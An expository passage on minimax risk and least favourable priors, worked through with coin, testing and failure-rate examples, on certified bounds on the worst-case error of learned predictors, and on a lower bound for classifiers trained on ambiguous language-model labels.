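# Minimax risk, least favourable priors and certified bounds on the worst-case error of learned predictors

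## Risk, priors and the game against Nature

Statistical decision theory is the branch of statistics that judges a method by its expected loss. It covers any rule that turns data into a decision, such as an estimate of a drug's effect, a diagnosis from a scan, or the label a neural network assigns to an image. How well a rule does usually depends on facts its user does not know. Under the minimax approach, the user considers the largest expected loss each rule could have, whatever those facts are, and looks for the rule that makes this loss smallest. The statistician Abraham Wald built the general theory in the 1930s and 1940s. The question of worst-case performance now also arises for predictors learned from data, because a low average error on test examples does not show how large the error could be elsewhere.

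### Loss and risk in a single coin toss

Someone holds one of two coins, either a fair coin that lands heads half the time or a biased coin that lands heads a quarter of the time. A statistician sees one toss and has to name the coin. *Super-Nash Performance* (2019) uses this task to illustrate Wald's theory. In machine-learning terms, it is a very simple classification problem in which the toss is the input, the coin is the label, and the statistician's rule is the classifier.

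The *loss* measures how bad a decision is, given the truth. Here it is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one, a type of loss that Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, thought worth studying for its own sake. The true coin is the *state of Nature*, written θ, and a rule that turns data into decisions is a *procedure*, written δ. The *risk* R(θ, δ) is the procedure's expected loss for a fixed state, averaged over tosses but not over coins. With losses of 0 and 1, the risk is the probability of a wrong answer. A procedure's *risk function* gives its risk for each state.

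If the statistician leaves nothing to chance, there are four possible procedures.

| Procedure | Risk if the coin is biased | Risk if the coin is fair | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "biased" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always answer "fair" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Follow the toss: "fair" on heads, "biased" on tails | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Invert the toss: "biased" on heads, "fair" on tails | 3/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

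Following the toss gives the wrong answer for a biased coin only when heads comes up, and for a fair coin only when tails comes up, so its risks are 1/4 and 1/2. The last column gives the *worst-case risk*, the largest risk of a procedure over all the states. No procedure has the smallest entry in both of the middle columns, so choosing the one with the least risk requires a rule for reducing each procedure's two risks to a single number.

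One option is to average the risk over states, weighted by a *prior*, which is a probability distribution over states. Suppose the coin comes from a drawer with equal numbers of each kind. Following the toss then errs with probability ½ × ¼ + ½ × ½ = 3/8, and no other procedure does better. The *Bayes risk* of a prior is the smallest average risk that any procedure can achieve when the state is drawn from that prior, so here it is 3/8. A procedure that achieves this minimum is a *Bayes procedure*.

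The other option, which needs no drawer, is to compare procedures by their worst-case risk. The *minimax risk* is the smallest worst-case risk that any allowed procedure can achieve, in symbols the minimum over δ of the maximum over θ of R(θ, δ). Among the four procedures in the table it is 1/2, and following the toss attains it. The minimax risk depends on which procedures are allowed, and the statistician can do better than 1/2 by adding a little randomness.

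### The game and the order of play

Wald treated the choice of a procedure as a zero-sum game. The statistician picks a procedure, Nature picks a state, and the risk is the statistician's loss and Nature's gain. Owhadi and Scovel (2015), in *Towards Machine Wald*, trace the idea to John von Neumann's game theory, which Wald cited, and a biography at the University of St Andrews notes that Wald's 1950 book describes the connection at length. Treating Nature as an opponent who wants the risk to be large helps find the state in which it is largest, and doesn't require believing that the world is hostile.

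*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) also treats a version of the game that replaces raw loss with *regret*, the shortfall from the best procedure for the true state. Loss and regret differ by a term that depends only on the state, so for any fixed prior the same procedures are best under both, although the least favourable prior may differ. In the coin game the two are equal, because someone who knew the coin would never be wrong.

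The outcome depends on who commits first. If Nature reveals its coin first, the statistician names the same coin and has zero loss. If the statistician first commits to one of the four procedures, Nature can pick the worse coin for that procedure, making the risk at least 1/2. *Learning Minimax Estimators via Online Learning* (2020) points out that, for typical losses, the value is zero when Nature must reveal a single state first and positive when the statistician must go first. Because of this gap, the game has no single value.

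Both players can hide which strategy they will play, even when they go first, by using a *mixed strategy*, which is a random choice among strategies. For Nature, this is a probability distribution over states, or a prior. For the statistician, it is a randomised procedure, as Lyapunov's encyclopaedia entry *Statistical game* explains.

Suppose Nature first commits to a prior that gives the biased coin probability q. The statistician knows q but not which coin came out. Always answering "fair" has an average loss of q, always answering "biased" has 1 − q, and following the toss has 1/2 − q/4. (Inverting the toss never beats following it.) The Bayes risk is the smallest of these three. It rises with q to a maximum of 2/5 at q = 2/5, then falls. A prior with the largest possible Bayes risk is called a *least favourable prior*, so here it puts 2/5 on the biased coin and 3/5 on the fair one. This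 prior is unfavourable because after a tail, the more likely outcome of the toss, the two coins are equally probable and the statistician has no reason to prefer either answer.

Now suppose the statistician commits first but may randomize. The statistician answers "fair" on heads and, on tails, answers "biased" with probability 4/5 and "fair" with probability 1/5. This rule errs with probability 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/5 = 2/5 if the coin is biased and 1/2 × 4/5 = 2/5 if it is fair. Nature therefore gains nothing by choosing one coin over the other, and the statistician's worst-case error probability falls from 1/2 to 2/5.

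Both orders of play now give 2/5, as the minimax theorem guarantees for finite games like this one. *Statistical minimax theorems via nonstandard analysis* (2022) notes that the finite theorem fails without randomised procedures. In the coin example, with only the four fixed rules, Nature can secure 2/5 by going first with a prior, while the statistician who goes first can do no better than 1/2.

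Randomising can help only the player who commits first. If Nature announces a prior, some fixed rule does as well as any randomised one, and if the statistician announces a procedure, Nature can put all the probability on a state where the risk is highest. Kempthorne (2016), in *Minimax Procedures*, a set of MIT lecture slides, calls such a reply the prior that is "least favorable to" that procedure. When no procedure is named, "least favourable prior" means the one that maximises the Bayes risk. The two can differ. The prior least favourable to following the toss puts all the probability on the fair coin, where the risk is 1/2, but a statistician who knew that prior could always answer "fair" and have zero risk.

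A least favourable prior is Nature's move in a game, not a belief about how often each state occurs. It is convenient for computation because, as Lyapunov remarks, the game is often easier to solve from Nature's side than from the statistician's. Readers have not always understood it this way. Owhadi and Scovel quote Wald's colleague Jacob Wolfowitz, who thought that an important early paper of Wald's went almost unnoticed, perhaps because its Bayes solutions, which Wald used only as a tool, put people off.

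### What is left for Nature when the distribution is known

A learned predictor has a single average error on a known distribution, so asking for its worst-case error there, as people sometimes do, has no literal meaning. In the earlier example of a drawer with equal numbers of fair and biased coins, a statistician who knows both the proportions and the chances of heads will err 3/8 of the time by following the toss, and that average is the only error to report. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024), a survey of decision-making under uncertain probabilities, describes the general version as minimising an expected loss under one given distribution. The average may still be very hard to compute, since it is an integral over many dimensions, but the problem involves no opponent.

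"Worst-case error" is meaningful only if part of the problem is left unspecified. There are at least four ways to do this, and a bound on the error means something different in each.

**A known family with an unknown parameter.** The coin game is an example, since the statistician knows how each coin behaves but not which coin it is. *Approximate Minimax Estimation of a Bounded Normal Mean via Stochastic Mirror Ascent* (Montiel Olea and Zubova, 2026) studies the standard continuous example, the bounded normal mean. An observation Y follows a bell curve with variance 1 and unknown centre θ, which lies between −m and m. The statistician estimates θ, and the loss is the squared error. A bound of v on the worst-case risk means that, for every centre in the interval, the squared error averages at most v over repeated observations, though a single estimate may still be far off. Knowing the interval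 helps even without game theory, because whenever Y falls outside it, the nearest endpoint is closer to θ than Y is.

In one version of the game, the statistician knows how often each input occurs and Nature chooses the labels. The labelling rule must be restricted, because otherwise Nature can give every input the opposite of a fixed classifier's answer and make its error rate 1. Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, takes the distribution of the inputs as given and assumes that the average response is a linear function of d input variables, with coefficients that Nature chooses freely and noise of variance at most σ². The learner sees n labelled examples and is judged by the excess of its squared prediction error over that of the true linear rule. Mourtada proved that ordinary least squares is exactly minimax for every input distribution with finite minimax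 risk. The risk is infinite when the inputs have a positive chance of all falling in one hyperplane, because the examples may then contain no information about some direction. The minimax risk is never below σ²d/(n − d + 1), which is about 0.11 with 10 variables, 100 examples and σ² = 1.

In Mourtada's game, such a figure bounds the risk of the whole learning method, averaged over both training samples and new inputs. The guarantee does not automatically apply to the predictor learned from one particular sample. If Nature may still choose any true coefficients after that predictor is fixed, it can put them arbitrarily far from the learned ones, so the predictor's worst-case error is infinite.

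**A set of distributions around a known one.** Perhaps the drawer is labelled as holding equal numbers of fair and biased coins, but the true share of biased coins could be anything from 2/5 to 3/5. Following the toss has error 1/2 − q/4 when the share is q, so its worst-case risk over the set is 0.40, against 0.375 at the centre. A bound on this worst-case risk covers the average error under every distribution in the set. When the set shrinks to its centre, Nature has only one distribution to choose, and the worst-case risk is the ordinary average error under it.

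In one version of the game, Nature may alter an input within stated limits after it has appeared, as when somebody adds a faint pattern to an image. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in limits on their sensitivity, calls a classifier ε-robust at an input if every input within distance ε receives the same label. It then measures the probability that a prediction is both correct and robust. A bound of this kind applies to every permitted alteration, including ones that would almost never occur by chance.

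The coin example shows why this last reading needs caution. Suppose an assistant may turn the coin over before the statistician looks. The assistant can then make the rule of following the toss fail every time. Always answering "fair" is unaffected by the assistant, but with the balanced drawer it is wrong half the time. Brau and colleagues make the same point about neural networks, that proving a prediction is stable does not show that it is correct. A model that is confidently wrong may be provably wrong for a whole neighbourhood of inputs.

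### Certificates

A *certificate* is a proved bound on worst-case risk, stated together with its assumptions and, where there is one, its confidence level. The main assumption is always some *uncertainty set*: the parameters, inputs or distributions from which Nature may choose. (Usage varies. Brau and colleagues give the name to a distance within which a prediction provably cannot change; counting the test examples that are correctly classified with a large enough distance turns it into a bound on error for that test set.)

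Owhadi and Scovel bound an unknown quantity by the largest value it reaches anywhere in the uncertainty set. If the truth lies in the set, the true value cannot exceed that maximum, and nobody could prove a smaller bound from the same information. For example, if all that is known about a predictor's loss is that it lies between 0 and 1 and averages at most 0.1, the loss can be 0.5 or more at most a fifth of the time. This bound cannot be improved, because a predictor that loses exactly 0.5 on a fifth of its cases and nothing on the rest reaches it. Owhadi and Scovel apply the same reasoning to engineering safety, where an authority sets the highest acceptable probability of failure. The system is safe if the upper bound on its failure probability is below that threshold, and unsafe if the lower bound is above it. If the threshold falls between the two bounds, the available information does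 not determine whether the system is safe.

A certificate guarantees its bound only if the truth lies in the uncertainty set. Outside the set, the bound may be true or false. The certificate of 0.40 for the uncertain drawer assumes that the share of biased coins is between 2/5 and 3/5. If the real share is 3/10, following the toss errs 42.5% of the time and the bound is false. If the real share is 9/10, the error is 27.5% and the bound is true, although the proof does not cover this case. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) makes this precise for sets of distributions built from data: having the true distribution inside the set is sufficient for the bound but not necessary, and a smaller set can sometimes be enough for one particular decision problem.

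When the set comes from data, the sample may also be unrepresentative. Kuhn and colleagues therefore define a loss certificate as a number, computed from the training sample, that the true expected loss stays below with probability at least 1 − η. At η = 0.05, up to one training sample in twenty may yield a number that is too low. *Conformal-DRO* (2026) states its guarantee in the same form, as an upper bound on the expected cost of a chosen decision with confidence 1 − α. Without the confidence level, either statement would be stronger than its proof supports.

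An error rate found by searching is only a lower bound on the worst case, so it cannot certify that the worst case is no higher. For example, a tester who tries the rule of following the toss only on the biased coin will correctly report an error rate of 1/4, although the worst-case rate is 1/2. Adversarial training, which trains a network on the most damaging altered inputs that a search can find, has the same weakness. As Brau and colleagues explain, the search only approximates the true maximum, so training reduces a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

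### Finding the best predictor and bounding a given one

The discussion so far has involved two problems, finding the procedure with the smallest worst-case risk and bounding the worst-case risk of a given procedure. In the coin game, solving the second problem for the rule of following the toss means comparing two risks, 1/4 and 1/2, and reporting the larger. Solving the first means searching over every procedure, including randomised ones, which gives a smallest worst-case risk of 2/5.

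A guarantee can be valid for a procedure that is far from the best. In *Sharp Minimax Theory for Randomized Experiments*, Sudijono, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2026) studied trials in which each of n participants either receives a treatment or does not, and each outcome is yes or no. Nature fixes what would happen to every participant with and without the treatment. The statistician chooses how to assign the treatment and how to estimate its average effect, and the loss is the squared error. They reduced this to a much smaller game, in which the minimax risk equals the Bayes risk of a least favourable prior, and which a computer can solve for trials of up to a few hundred people. With 100 participants, the standard practice of treating a random half and comparing the two averages has a worst-case risk about 40% above the minimum. The relative gap closes as trials grow. The standard method's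 error bound is still valid, but the minimax calculation also shows how much any other method could improve on it.

The two jobs also need different mathematics. Finding the best predictor through a minimax theorem requires convexity on the learner's side. Roughly, any blend of two allowed procedures must itself be allowed, and must do no worse than the corresponding average of their risks. Randomisation supplied this in the coin game. Bounding a given predictor does not require this convexity, because the predictor is fixed. It involves only the *inner maximisation*, which is the problem of finding Nature's best reply to that predictor. Kuhn and colleagues call this "nature's subproblem". It can be extremely hard to solve exactly, but any proved overestimate of what Nature could achieve is a valid certificate, even if it is loose. An underestimate is not a certificate, however close it is.

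## How a saddle point bounds worst-case error from both sides

In the coin game, Nature's best prior and the statistician's best randomised rule both gave 2/5. Together the two calculations fix the minimax risk without a search through all possible rules. The same argument works in any decision problem where both calculations are feasible.

### Weak duality

Write r(π, δ) for the average risk of the procedure δ when Nature draws the state from the prior π. For every prior and every procedure:

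- The Bayes risk of π is at most r(π, δ), by definition.
- r(π, δ) is at most the worst-case risk of δ, because an average cannot exceed its largest term.

The Bayes risk of any prior never exceeds the worst-case risk of any procedure, a result called *weak duality*. It requires no convexity assumption and no knowledge of how the procedure works, so it applies to a formula, a neural network or a person's guess.

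Hoff's lecture notes *Minimax estimation* (2013) use the inequality to bound the minimax risk from below. The Bayes risk of any prior is a lower bound, and the worst-case risk of any procedure is an upper bound. In the coin game, the even prior has a Bayes risk of 3/8 and the rule of following the toss has a worst-case risk of 1/2. The minimax risk therefore lies between 3/8 and 1/2, and no other rule can have a worst-case risk more than 1/8 below that of following the toss.

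### When the two bounds meet

Suppose that δ* is a Bayes procedure for the prior π*, and that its risk in every state is at most the Bayes risk of π*. Then δ* is minimax and π* is least favourable. By weak duality, no procedure can have a worst-case risk below the Bayes risk of π*, and the worst-case risk of δ* does not exceed this bound. Weak duality also implies that no prior can have a Bayes risk above the worst-case risk of δ*, and π* reaches this bound. Hoff adds that if δ* is the only Bayes procedure for π*, it is also the only minimax procedure.

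The pair is a saddle point, which means that for every other prior π and procedure δ,

r(π, δ*) ≤ r(π*, δ*) ≤ r(π*, δ).

A saddle point consists of a prior and a procedure such that changing only the prior cannot raise the risk and changing only the procedure cannot lower it. The proof that a pair is a saddle point is the same whether the pair was guessed or found by computer search.

Kempthorne restates the condition on δ* as a requirement that π* put all its probability on states where the risk of δ* is at its maximum. The easiest way to meet this condition is to find a Bayes procedure with the same risk in every state. Equal risk across only the states that have positive prior probability is not enough. For example, if the prior puts all its probability on the fair coin, always answering "fair" is a Bayes rule, but it is wrong every time on the biased coin.

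### A verdict from 100 tests

A system either never fails or fails on 1% of inputs. A tester runs 100 independent tests to decide which, with a loss of 1 for a wrong verdict. A single failure proves that the system is faulty. A run with no failures is ambiguous, because a faulty system produces one with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.366.

| Verdict after a clean run | Error if the system never fails | Error if it fails on 1% of inputs | Worst-case risk |
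|---|---|---|---|
| "Never fails" | 0 | 0.366 | 0.366 |
| "Faulty" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "Faulty" with probability 0.268, otherwise "never fails" | 0.268 | 0.268 | 0.268 |

Suppose the prior puts probability q on "never fails". Passing the system after a clean run gives an average error of 0.366(1 − q), and calling it faulty gives an average error of q. The Bayes risk is the smaller of the two. With an even prior it is 0.183, so every rule for reaching a verdict has at least an 18.3% chance of being wrong in one of the two states. This lower bound is largest when the two average errors are equal, at q = 0.366/1.366 = 0.268. The Bayes risk is then also 0.268, and the randomised verdict in the last row has this risk in both states. That verdict is therefore minimax, and the prior is least favourable.

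Le Cam's two-point method, a standard way of proving lower bounds, puts an even prior on two states that are hard to tell apart. The strength of the bound depends on the *total variation distance* between the data the two states produce, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Here that event is "at least one failure", which has probability 0 in one state and 0.634 in the other, so the distance is 0.634. *NL-PAC* (Anahtarci, 2026), a paper on learning from labels that a language model supplies, proves that the minimax risk in a two-state problem of this kind lies between (1 − d)/2 and 1 − d, where d is the distance. The bounds here are 0.183 and 0.366, and the true value is 0.268.

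The exact value also shows how much testing a stronger guarantee would require. Reducing the worst-case chance of a wrong verdict to 5% takes 293 pass-or-fail tests, and no method of analysis can achieve this with fewer. The minimax risk depends heavily on which states Nature may choose. If the faulty system failed on only 0.1% of inputs, the risk after 100 tests would be 0.475, hardly better than tossing a coin.

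### What the minimax theorems require

A saddle point can be verified only once someone has found it, but a minimax theorem gives conditions under which the best lower and upper bounds are equal even if the strategies are unknown. John von Neumann's original theorem covers games in which each player mixes over finitely many options. Sion (1958), in *On General Minimax Theorems*, recounts that Wald and others extended it to infinite-dimensional strategy sets while still assuming a linear payoff.

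In the form most textbooks follow, Wald's conditions require that the loss vary continuously with both the decision and the state, and that the set of states be finite or *compact*. A set of numbers is compact if it is closed and bounded. More generally, in the spaces that matter here, every sequence in a compact set has a subsequence that converges to a member of the set. Delatte (2026), in *Existence of Maximin Priors and Statistical Minimax Theorems*, notes that these conditions generally guarantee both a minimax procedure and a least favourable prior but are too strict for many applications.

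Sion's theorem asks for less. Let the learner choose x from a set X and Nature choose y from a set Y, with f(x, y) as the learner's loss. As *Two characterizations of quasiconvexity* (2024) sets it out, the theorem assumes that:

- both sets are convex, and X is compact;
- for each fixed y, the loss is lower semicontinuous and quasi-convex in x;
- for each fixed x, the loss is upper semicontinuous and quasi-concave in y.

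Under these conditions, the order of play does not matter: the minimum over x of the supremum over y equals the supremum over y of the minimum over x. (A supremum is a least upper bound, which a player may approach without reaching.) *Lower semicontinuous* means that the loss cannot jump upwards at the limit of a sequence, though it may jump down. *Quasi-convex* means that the choices with a loss at or below any given level form a convex set. The conditions for Nature are the same, but with the sign of the loss reversed.

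In a statistical game, x is the learner's randomised procedure, y is Nature's prior and f is the average risk. Randomisation makes f linear in x and the use of priors makes it linear in y, so f is quasi-convex in x and quasi-concave in y. When the learner instead chooses the weights of a neural network, this convexity is generally missing and the theorem does not apply.

The proof in *Barycentric Weak Inner-Product Gromov-Wasserstein* (2026), a paper on optimal transport, helps show what each condition is for. Let r be any number slightly above the largest Bayes risk. For each prior, the set of procedures with average risk at most r has at least one member. If a single procedure belongs to all of these sets, its worst-case risk is at most r, which is what the theorem requires. Semicontinuity makes each set closed, and quasi-convexity makes it convex. If a finite number of the sets had no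 common member, quasi-concavity would allow the corresponding priors to be blended into one under which every procedure has average risk above r. This is impossible because r is above the largest Bayes risk. Any finite number of the sets therefore share a member, and compactness extends this to all of them.

A small game shows that the order of play can matter when these conditions fail. Nature picks a whole number, and the statistician, who has no data, must name one at least as large or lose 1. If the statistician commits first, even to a random choice, Nature can pick a number so large that the statistician almost certainly loses, so the game's value is 1. If Nature commits first to a prior, the statistician can name a number large enough to win almost certainly, and the value is 0. Both players may randomise, so convexity holds, but the statistician's options are not compact. Adding the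 answer "infinity" makes them compact, and if that answer always wins, both orders give 0. If it always loses, the values are again 1 and 0, because for any number Nature picks, the loss is 0 for all large enough finite answers but 1 at their limit, infinity.

Delatte uses the same device in estimation, adding infinity as a possible estimate with infinite loss. This does no harm because the loss already grows without limit as estimates get larger. The resulting theorem allows an unbounded set of states. Roughly, it requires a compact set of decisions, a closed convex set of procedures, a convex set of priors, data distributions that all have densities relative to one common measure, and a loss that is lower semicontinuous in the decision. The game then has the same value whichever player moves first, and a minimax procedure exists.

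### When no prior is least favourable

Semicontinuity also determines whether a player has an optimal strategy or can only approach the optimum. *A New Minimax Theorem for Randomized Algorithms* (2020) explains that a semicontinuous payoff attains its optimum on a compact set. Sion's theorem assumes compactness only for the learner's set, so it guarantees a minimax procedure but not a least favourable prior.

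Delatte gives a two-part condition for the prior. Some sequence of priors whose Bayes risks approach the supremum must converge to a prior that Nature is allowed to use, and the Bayes risk must not drop at the limit. Both parts hold if the set of states is compact and every procedure's risk is bounded and upper semicontinuous in the state. If the set is unbounded, Nature may be able to keep raising the Bayes risk by spreading its probability further out, and then the sequence has no limit among the priors.

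A least favourable prior may not exist, even in a problem as familiar as estimating a mean. Suppose n measurements of an unknown mean, which may be any real number, have normally distributed errors of known variance σ². Their average has a risk of σ²/n under squared error, whatever the mean. Under a normal prior with centre 0 and variance τ², the Bayes risk is 1/(n/σ² + 1/τ²), which is below σ²/n but approaches it as τ² grows. If σ²/n is 1, the Bayes risk is 0.9 at τ² = 9 and 0.99 at τ² = 99. Hoff shows that no prior gives a Bayes risk of 1, so none is least favourable.

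The average is still minimax. By weak duality, each prior in the sequence gives a lower bound on any procedure's worst-case risk, and these bounds rise to the worst-case risk of the average, so no procedure can do better. In practice the limit is unnecessary, because the prior with τ² = 99 alone proves that the average's worst-case risk is within 1% of the best possible. Hodges and Lehmann, in *Some Applications of the Cramer-Rao Inequality*, call Wald's method of working through priors "completely satisfactory" when the minimax estimate is Bayes for some prior. In that paper they instead used a general lower bound on the variance of an estimate to work on minimax problems.

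Hoff proves that if a procedure is minimax over a subset of states, and its worst-case risk is no higher over the full set, it is minimax over the full set too. This holds because adding states cannot lower the worst-case risk of any competing procedure. For example, the average of n measurements is minimax over normal distributions with variance at most M, with a worst-case risk of M/n. Its worst-case risk is the same over all distributions with variance at most M, so it is minimax over those as well.

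### Estimating a failure rate from 100 tests

Now let the failure rate θ be any number from 0 to 1. The tester sees X failures in n independent tests and must estimate θ, with squared error as the loss. The natural estimate is the sample proportion X/n, whose risk is θ(1 − θ)/n. The risk is largest at θ = 1/2, where it equals 0.0025 for n = 100.

To find a minimax estimate, Hoff looks for a Bayes estimate with constant risk, starting from the beta distributions, a family of priors on the interval from 0 to 1. Under a beta prior with parameters a and b, the Bayes estimate is (X + a)/(n + a + b), as if the tester had already seen a failures and b successes. Its risk is

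[nθ(1 − θ) + (a − (a + b)θ)²] / (n + a + b)².

The terms containing θ cancel when a = b = √n/2. For n = 100, a = b = 5, and the numerator becomes 100θ − 100θ² + 25 − 100θ + 100θ², which is 25 for every θ. The estimate is (X + 5)/110 and its risk is 25/110² = 0.00207. For any n, the risk is 1/(4(1 + √n)²). The estimate is Bayes for the beta prior with both parameters equal to 5, and its risk never exceeds its Bayes risk, so it is minimax and that prior is least favourable.

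That prior puts about 96% of its probability between 0.2 and 0.8, where failure rates are hardest to estimate. Any other prior with the same first n + 1 moments (the averages of θ, θ² and so on) is also least favourable, because the Bayes estimate depends only on those moments.

Unlike the verdict on the two systems, this estimate involves no randomisation. *Some Problems in Minimax Point Estimation* (Hodges and Lehmann, 1950) showed that non-random estimates are enough when the loss is a convex function of the estimate, as squared error is. A tester who plans to choose between two estimates at random can report their average instead, and the expected loss will be no higher, whereas verdicts that are either right or wrong cannot be averaged.

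The same estimate also applies when each test gives a score anywhere between 0 and 1, instead of a pass or failure, and the tester wants the mean score. The total score then replaces X. Among all distributions on this interval with a given mean, the one that puts all its probability on 0 and 1 has the largest variance. Such scores are therefore the worst case, and Hoff concludes that the estimate is minimax over all distributions on the interval.

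### Is the minimax criterion too pessimistic?

With 100 tests and a true failure rate θ of 0.1, the sample proportion has a risk of 0.0009, less than half the minimax estimate's 0.00207. At θ = 0.01, the minimax estimate's risk is about 21 times that of the sample proportion. The minimax estimate has the lower risk only when θ is between about 0.29 and 0.71, and then by at most about 17%. If all 100 tests pass, the minimax estimate of the failure rate is still 4.5%. Anyone testing a system built to be reliable would therefore have good reason to prefer the sample proportion, and more data strengthens that reason. With 10,000 tests, the minimax estimate reduces the worst-case risk by just 2%, and it has the lower risk only when θ is between about 0.43 and 0.57.

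When someone estimates three or more normal means at once, the sample averages are minimax, but other estimates have a lower total risk for every possible set of means. The advantage of those estimates vanishes as the means become very large, so their worst-case risk is the same and they are minimax too. If the variance of the measurements is unknown and unbounded, every estimate of a normal mean has infinite worst-case risk. Hoff points out that every estimate is then trivially minimax, so the criterion no longer distinguishes between them.

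Ignoring the worst case is also dangerous, though. Hoff's example is a rule due to Hodges for estimating a mean that might be exactly zero. The rule uses the sample average, or zero if the average is smaller in absolute value than n^(−1/4). For any fixed nonzero mean, it eventually does as well as the average as n grows, and at zero it does far better. But at every sample size it does badly for some means close to zero. With 10,000 measurements of variance 1 and a true mean of 0.05, it almost always gives zero, and its squared error is about 25 times that of the average. As n grows, the ratio of the rule's worst-case risk to that of the average increases without limit, which comparing their large-n performance at each fixed mean would not reveal.

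Part of the pessimism in the failure-rate example comes from the loss. Under squared error, a miss of two percentage points counts the same whether the true rate is 1% or 50%. If the squared error is divided by θ(1 − θ), the sample proportion has the same risk, 1/n, at every failure rate. Because its risk is constant and it is the Bayes estimate for a uniform prior, the sample proportion is minimax under this loss.

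The more general reply is to limit the priors Nature can choose. In *Γ-minimax* decisions, the statistician specifies a set Γ of credible priors and seeks the procedure that minimises the largest average risk over Γ. This is the ordinary minimax criterion when Γ contains every prior and the Bayes criterion when it contains only one. Delatte's theorem covers any convex Γ, so the saddle-point argument still applies.

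Suppose, in the example with 100 tests, that past records show at least half of such systems never fail, so q is at least 1/2. Passing a system after a clean run then has an average error of 0.366(1 − q), which is at most 0.183. The even prior belongs to Γ and has a Bayes risk of 0.183, so the upper and lower bounds are equal. The even prior gave only a loose lower bound in the unrestricted game, but here it is least favourable, and the tester no longer needs to randomise.

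The tester gives up a guarantee for each state. If the system in hand is faulty, the chance of passing it is still 36.6%. The loss can be much larger when estimating a normal mean θ. Suppose we have one measurement Y with variance 1, and let Γ contain all priors under which θ² averages at most 1. The estimate Y/2 has risk (1 + θ²)/4, so its average risk is at most 1/2 under every prior in Γ. The normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1 has a Bayes risk of exactly 1/2, so it forms a saddle point with Y/2, at half the risk of the unrestricted game. But if the true mean is 5, the risk of Y/2 is 6.5, and it increases without limit as θ grows. A Γ-minimax guarantee is only as reliable as the evidence for Γ, and it applies to averages over the cases that Γ describes.

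### What a prior cannot prove about a deployed procedure

A Bayes risk is a lower bound on the worst-case risk of every procedure, including one already in use, but it is never an upper bound on that procedure's risk. Under the least favourable prior in the verdict example, a tester who declares every system faulty has an average error of 0.268. No rule has a lower average error under that prior, so this is a Bayes rule. Yet the tester is wrong about every system that never fails, so the rule's worst-case error is 1. Delatte notes that, in general, a Bayes procedure for a least favourable prior need not be minimax.

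An upper bound on the deployed procedure's worst-case error has to hold in every case the problem allows, and a better prior does not help establish one. A prior can instead show that no method can guarantee an error below a certain level.

### A floor on learning from a language model's labels

In July 2026, Anahtarci applied this kind of lower bound to the common practice of training a classifier on labels from a language model that follows written instructions. The instructions may be ambiguous. For example, instructions to label comments as toxic or safe may not specify whether sarcastic attacks such as "That was a brilliant move, genius" count as toxic. If the language model's labels don't depend on which reading the designer intended, collecting more of them cannot reveal that reading. Anahtarci calls such supervision *target-blind*.

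The state of Nature is the intended labelling of all inputs, and the distribution of inputs is fixed. A label is *admissible* for an input if the language model assigns it a probability of at least a fixed threshold τ, and Nature may choose any labelling that uses only admissible labels. The risk is the share of inputs on which the learned classifier disagrees with the intended labelling, averaged over training samples.

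Let D be the share of inputs with two or more admissible labels. By the theorem, every learning method has a worst-case risk of at least D/2, however many labels it collects. The proof uses two admissible labellings that differ on all of those inputs but give the same training data. The classifier can match at most one labelling on each of those inputs, so its two error rates add up to at least D, and the larger is at least D/2. This is the even prior on two states again, but here the data carry no information about which state is true.

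Anahtarci also found the exact minimax risk. If an input has k admissible labels, choosing one of them at random gives an error of 1 − 1/k whichever label is intended, and no method can improve on the average of this error over inputs. The average is D/2 when every input has at most two admissible labels, and higher when some have three. Anahtarci tried the calculation on published datasets with about 100 human judgements per item, using the share of people who chose a label in place of the model's probability. For MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the exact value was 0.386, compared with a D/2 of 0.376.

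The minimax risk applies to a learner that can still randomise. For any fixed, trained classifier, some admissible labelling disagrees with it on every disputed input, so its worst-case error over the admissible labellings is at least D, twice the lower bound on the minimax risk.

To estimate D, an auditor needs only unlabelled inputs and the model's label probabilities. The resulting floor is

½ × (observed share of ambiguous inputs − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))),

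or zero if this is negative, with confidence 1 − δ for N inputs. The guarantee assumes that:

- the inputs are independent draws from the distribution on which the classifier will be used;
- the number of labels is finite, and nearly every input has at least one admissible label;
- the supervision really is target-blind.

The audit cannot test the last of these, which has to follow from how the system is set up.

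Anahtarci audited Qwen 2.5–3B, a small open-weight model, on a content-moderation task with N = 100, τ = 0.20 and 90% confidence. With one prompt, 29% of the inputs had two admissible labels. Subtracting the sampling margin of 0.122 and halving gives a floor of 0.0838, so no method that learns from this model through this prompt can guarantee a lower worst-case error over the admissible labellings. On two control tasks with exact rules, the floor was zero, as expected.

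A paraphrase of the moderation prompt also gave a floor of zero, because the model put nearly all its probability on one label. A model can do this even when the instruction is ambiguous, so a floor of zero in the audit doesn't show that the task is clear. The result also depends on direct access to the model's probabilities. When Anahtarci estimated them from three sampled answers per input, every floor was zero, and a useful floor would have needed roughly 877 samples per input.

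The positive result is narrow, in part because the admissible labellings include ones that treat sarcasm as toxic in one comment and safe in the next, which no sensible designer would intend. Anahtarci therefore wrote out two consistent readings of the instruction, but could not extend the floor to them because the readings might give inadmissible labels on as many as 49% of inputs. The error against the designer's actual intention could also be below 8.4%, since a classifier may happen to learn the right reading. The floor does mean that buying more labels from the same model and prompt cannot close the gap. Reducing the floor takes a clearer instruction, a different model, or some supervision that reveals which reading is meant.

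## Computing a least favourable prior with a known margin of error

Most problems need a computer search to find a least favourable prior, although algebra was enough for the two coins and the failure rate. The standard test case for such a search is the bounded normal mean described earlier, with one observation Y of variance 1, a mean θ between −m and m, and squared error loss.

The simplest estimates multiply Y by a constant c. Their risk is c² + (1 − c)²θ², which is largest at the ends of the interval. Setting c = m²/(1 + m²) minimises this maximum, which then also equals m²/(1 + m²). For m = 1, the best linear estimate is Y/2, with a worst-case risk of 0.5.

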